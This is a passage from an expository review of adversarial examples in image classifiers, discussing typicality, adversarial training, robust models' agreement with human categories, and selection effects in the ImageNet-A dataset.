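An altered picture can look typical to people but be atypical in the network's feature space. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the classifier uses only the sum. By that measure, the altered item is five standard deviations from the centre of class A and three from the centre of class B, so it is a poor example of both but a better example of B.

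*The Odds are Odd* (2019) found something similar in real networks. Adversarial changes moved a picture much farther in feature space than random noise did. The altered pictures were also slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones (0.37 on average, against 0.27), so they were not borderline cases for the network.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (2019) used networks that predict descriptive attributes for each picture. For most altered pictures, the predicted attributes were closer to those of the wrong class than to those of the right one. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019), a classifier compared handwritten digits with 15 learned prototypes and placed an altered 2 nearest to a prototype of a 0. Overall, though, the altered digits were about as far from the right class as from the nearest wrong one. Some altered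 pictures therefore become good examples of the wrong class, while others fall between classes.

The agreement between typicality and error is partly circular, because both come from the same network. Whoever altered the picture was also trying to change its label, so its features probably would not have stayed typical of the correct class.

### Whether typical pictures are harder to alter

Typical pictures may need larger changes before a network mislabels them. Carlini and colleagues' comparison with people's choices of good and bad examples provides only weak support for this.

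Some pictures also seem vulnerable whichever network classifies them. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared two networks trained in different ways and found that over 65% of the altered pictures they misclassified were the same. Two examples it shows look a lot like the nearest picture in the wrong class, but two examples are weak evidence. Some overlap would also occur by chance if both networks failed often.

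The most detailed comparison involves adversarial training, which teaches a network to give altered pictures their correct labels. For each training picture x with label y, it looks for the change δ that causes the greatest loss, and then adjusts the network to reduce the average of those losses:

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Paiton and colleagues found that this moves the boundary away from pictures and flattens it. They also found that the training method affects the boundary much more than the network's design or accuracy does.

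Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, examined how small changes affect the classification of typical and atypical pictures in CIFAR-100. They measured typicality with Feldman's memorization score, which is how much more often networks label a picture correctly when it is in their training data than when it is not. About 40% of the training pictures scored above 0.15 and counted as atypical. A test picture counted as atypical if networks depended heavily on one of these training pictures to label it.

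The table gives the approximate accuracy of one network, a ResNet-18, on test pictures:

| Test pictures | Atypical pictures in the training data | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | All | 40 | 10 |
| Typical | All | 85 | 44 |
| Typical | None | 92 | 52 |

The network labelled altered pictures correctly much more often when they were typical, but it was also better at labelling the typical originals. Among pictures whose originals it had labelled correctly, it still labelled about half of the typical ones correctly after alteration (44 out of 85) and about a quarter of the atypical ones (10 out of 40). Correcting for accuracy on the originals thus reduces the advantage of typical pictures from about four to one to about two to one.

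The definitions also contribute to this difference. Xu and colleagues excluded from the typical group any test picture that normally trained networks labelled correctly less than 80% of the time, so the typical pictures were easy by selection. Nobody rated how typical they were, so the result concerns training typicality and may not hold for rated typicality.

The network learned to label nearly all the atypical training pictures correctly, and most of their altered versions. This helped it recognise new atypical pictures but not altered versions of them, on which its accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training. Xu and colleagues think that a network needs many similar examples to label a picture correctly after small changes, and an atypical picture has few or none.

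The last two rows of the table show that training on atypical pictures can lower accuracy on typical ones. When the researchers removed all the atypical pictures from training, accuracy rose by 7 points on unaltered typical pictures and by 8 points on altered ones. The harmful pictures seem to be those that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network trained to classify that picture as a plate becomes worse at distinguishing plates from apples. Normal training on the same pictures did not have this effect.

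### Robust models and human categories

Researchers call a network robust if its answer stays the same when a picture changes by less than some fixed amount. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that this amount can be too large. If a change that small turns one digit into another, a robust network will misclassify the new digit. A network should therefore keep its answer only until the category changes, and a fixed limit on pixel changes doesn't mark that point.

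Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks have the same category boundaries as people. They used four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, which correctly labelled 71% to 80% of ordinary pictures and 42% to 62% of altered ones. For each pair of classifiers, they used an image generator to make pictures that the two labelled differently with high confidence. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. For each of the 1,008 pictures, ten people chose between the two labels.

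The four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make the classifiers disagree with each other. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each picture always gave opposite answers and each person had to choose one of them. One classifier could still have agreed with people nearly every time, but none stood out, even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

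A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the classifiers were a little over halfway from chance to the level of agreement between people. The classifiers that best resisted small changes agreed with people no more often than the rest of the 17 did.

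Adversarial training controls a network's output on images very close to natural photographs, and these pictures are farther away. A network can learn to ignore an invisible change to a panda and still differ from people in which shapes it classifies as a panda. The result provides little evidence about typical pictures in particular, because the generated pictures did not always look natural, some were ambiguous, and nobody rated their typicality.

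### Photographs chosen because a classifier failed

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A in 2019 in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They gathered unaltered photographs from the web for 200 ImageNet classes and kept 7,500 that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The panda picture, by contrast, was one that the network labeled correctly until researchers altered it.

Other networks of the time did almost as badly as the ResNet-50, with accuracies around 2% or 3%. Newer models do far better. CLIP reached 77% in 2021. According to figures published with DINOv3 in 2025, SigLIP 2 reaches about 84% and DINOv3 with a text encoder about 85%. Most of the pictures therefore contain enough information to identify the object.

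The pictures in ImageNet-A were selected because a network mislabelled them, so they are not necessarily atypical. Suppose the selection had started with 10,000 photographs, of which people would call 2,000 atypical. If the network mislabelled 40% of these and 15% of the other 8,000, the final set would contain 800 atypical pictures and 1,200 typical ones. Most of the set would be typical, even though the network was almost three times as likely to mislabel an atypical picture.

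It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that oddness causes misclassification. If a web search returned mainly odd photographs, most of the misclassified ones would be odd even if oddness made no difference. To find out whether oddness matters, researchers would need typicality ratings for the photographs they discarded as well as the ones they kept.
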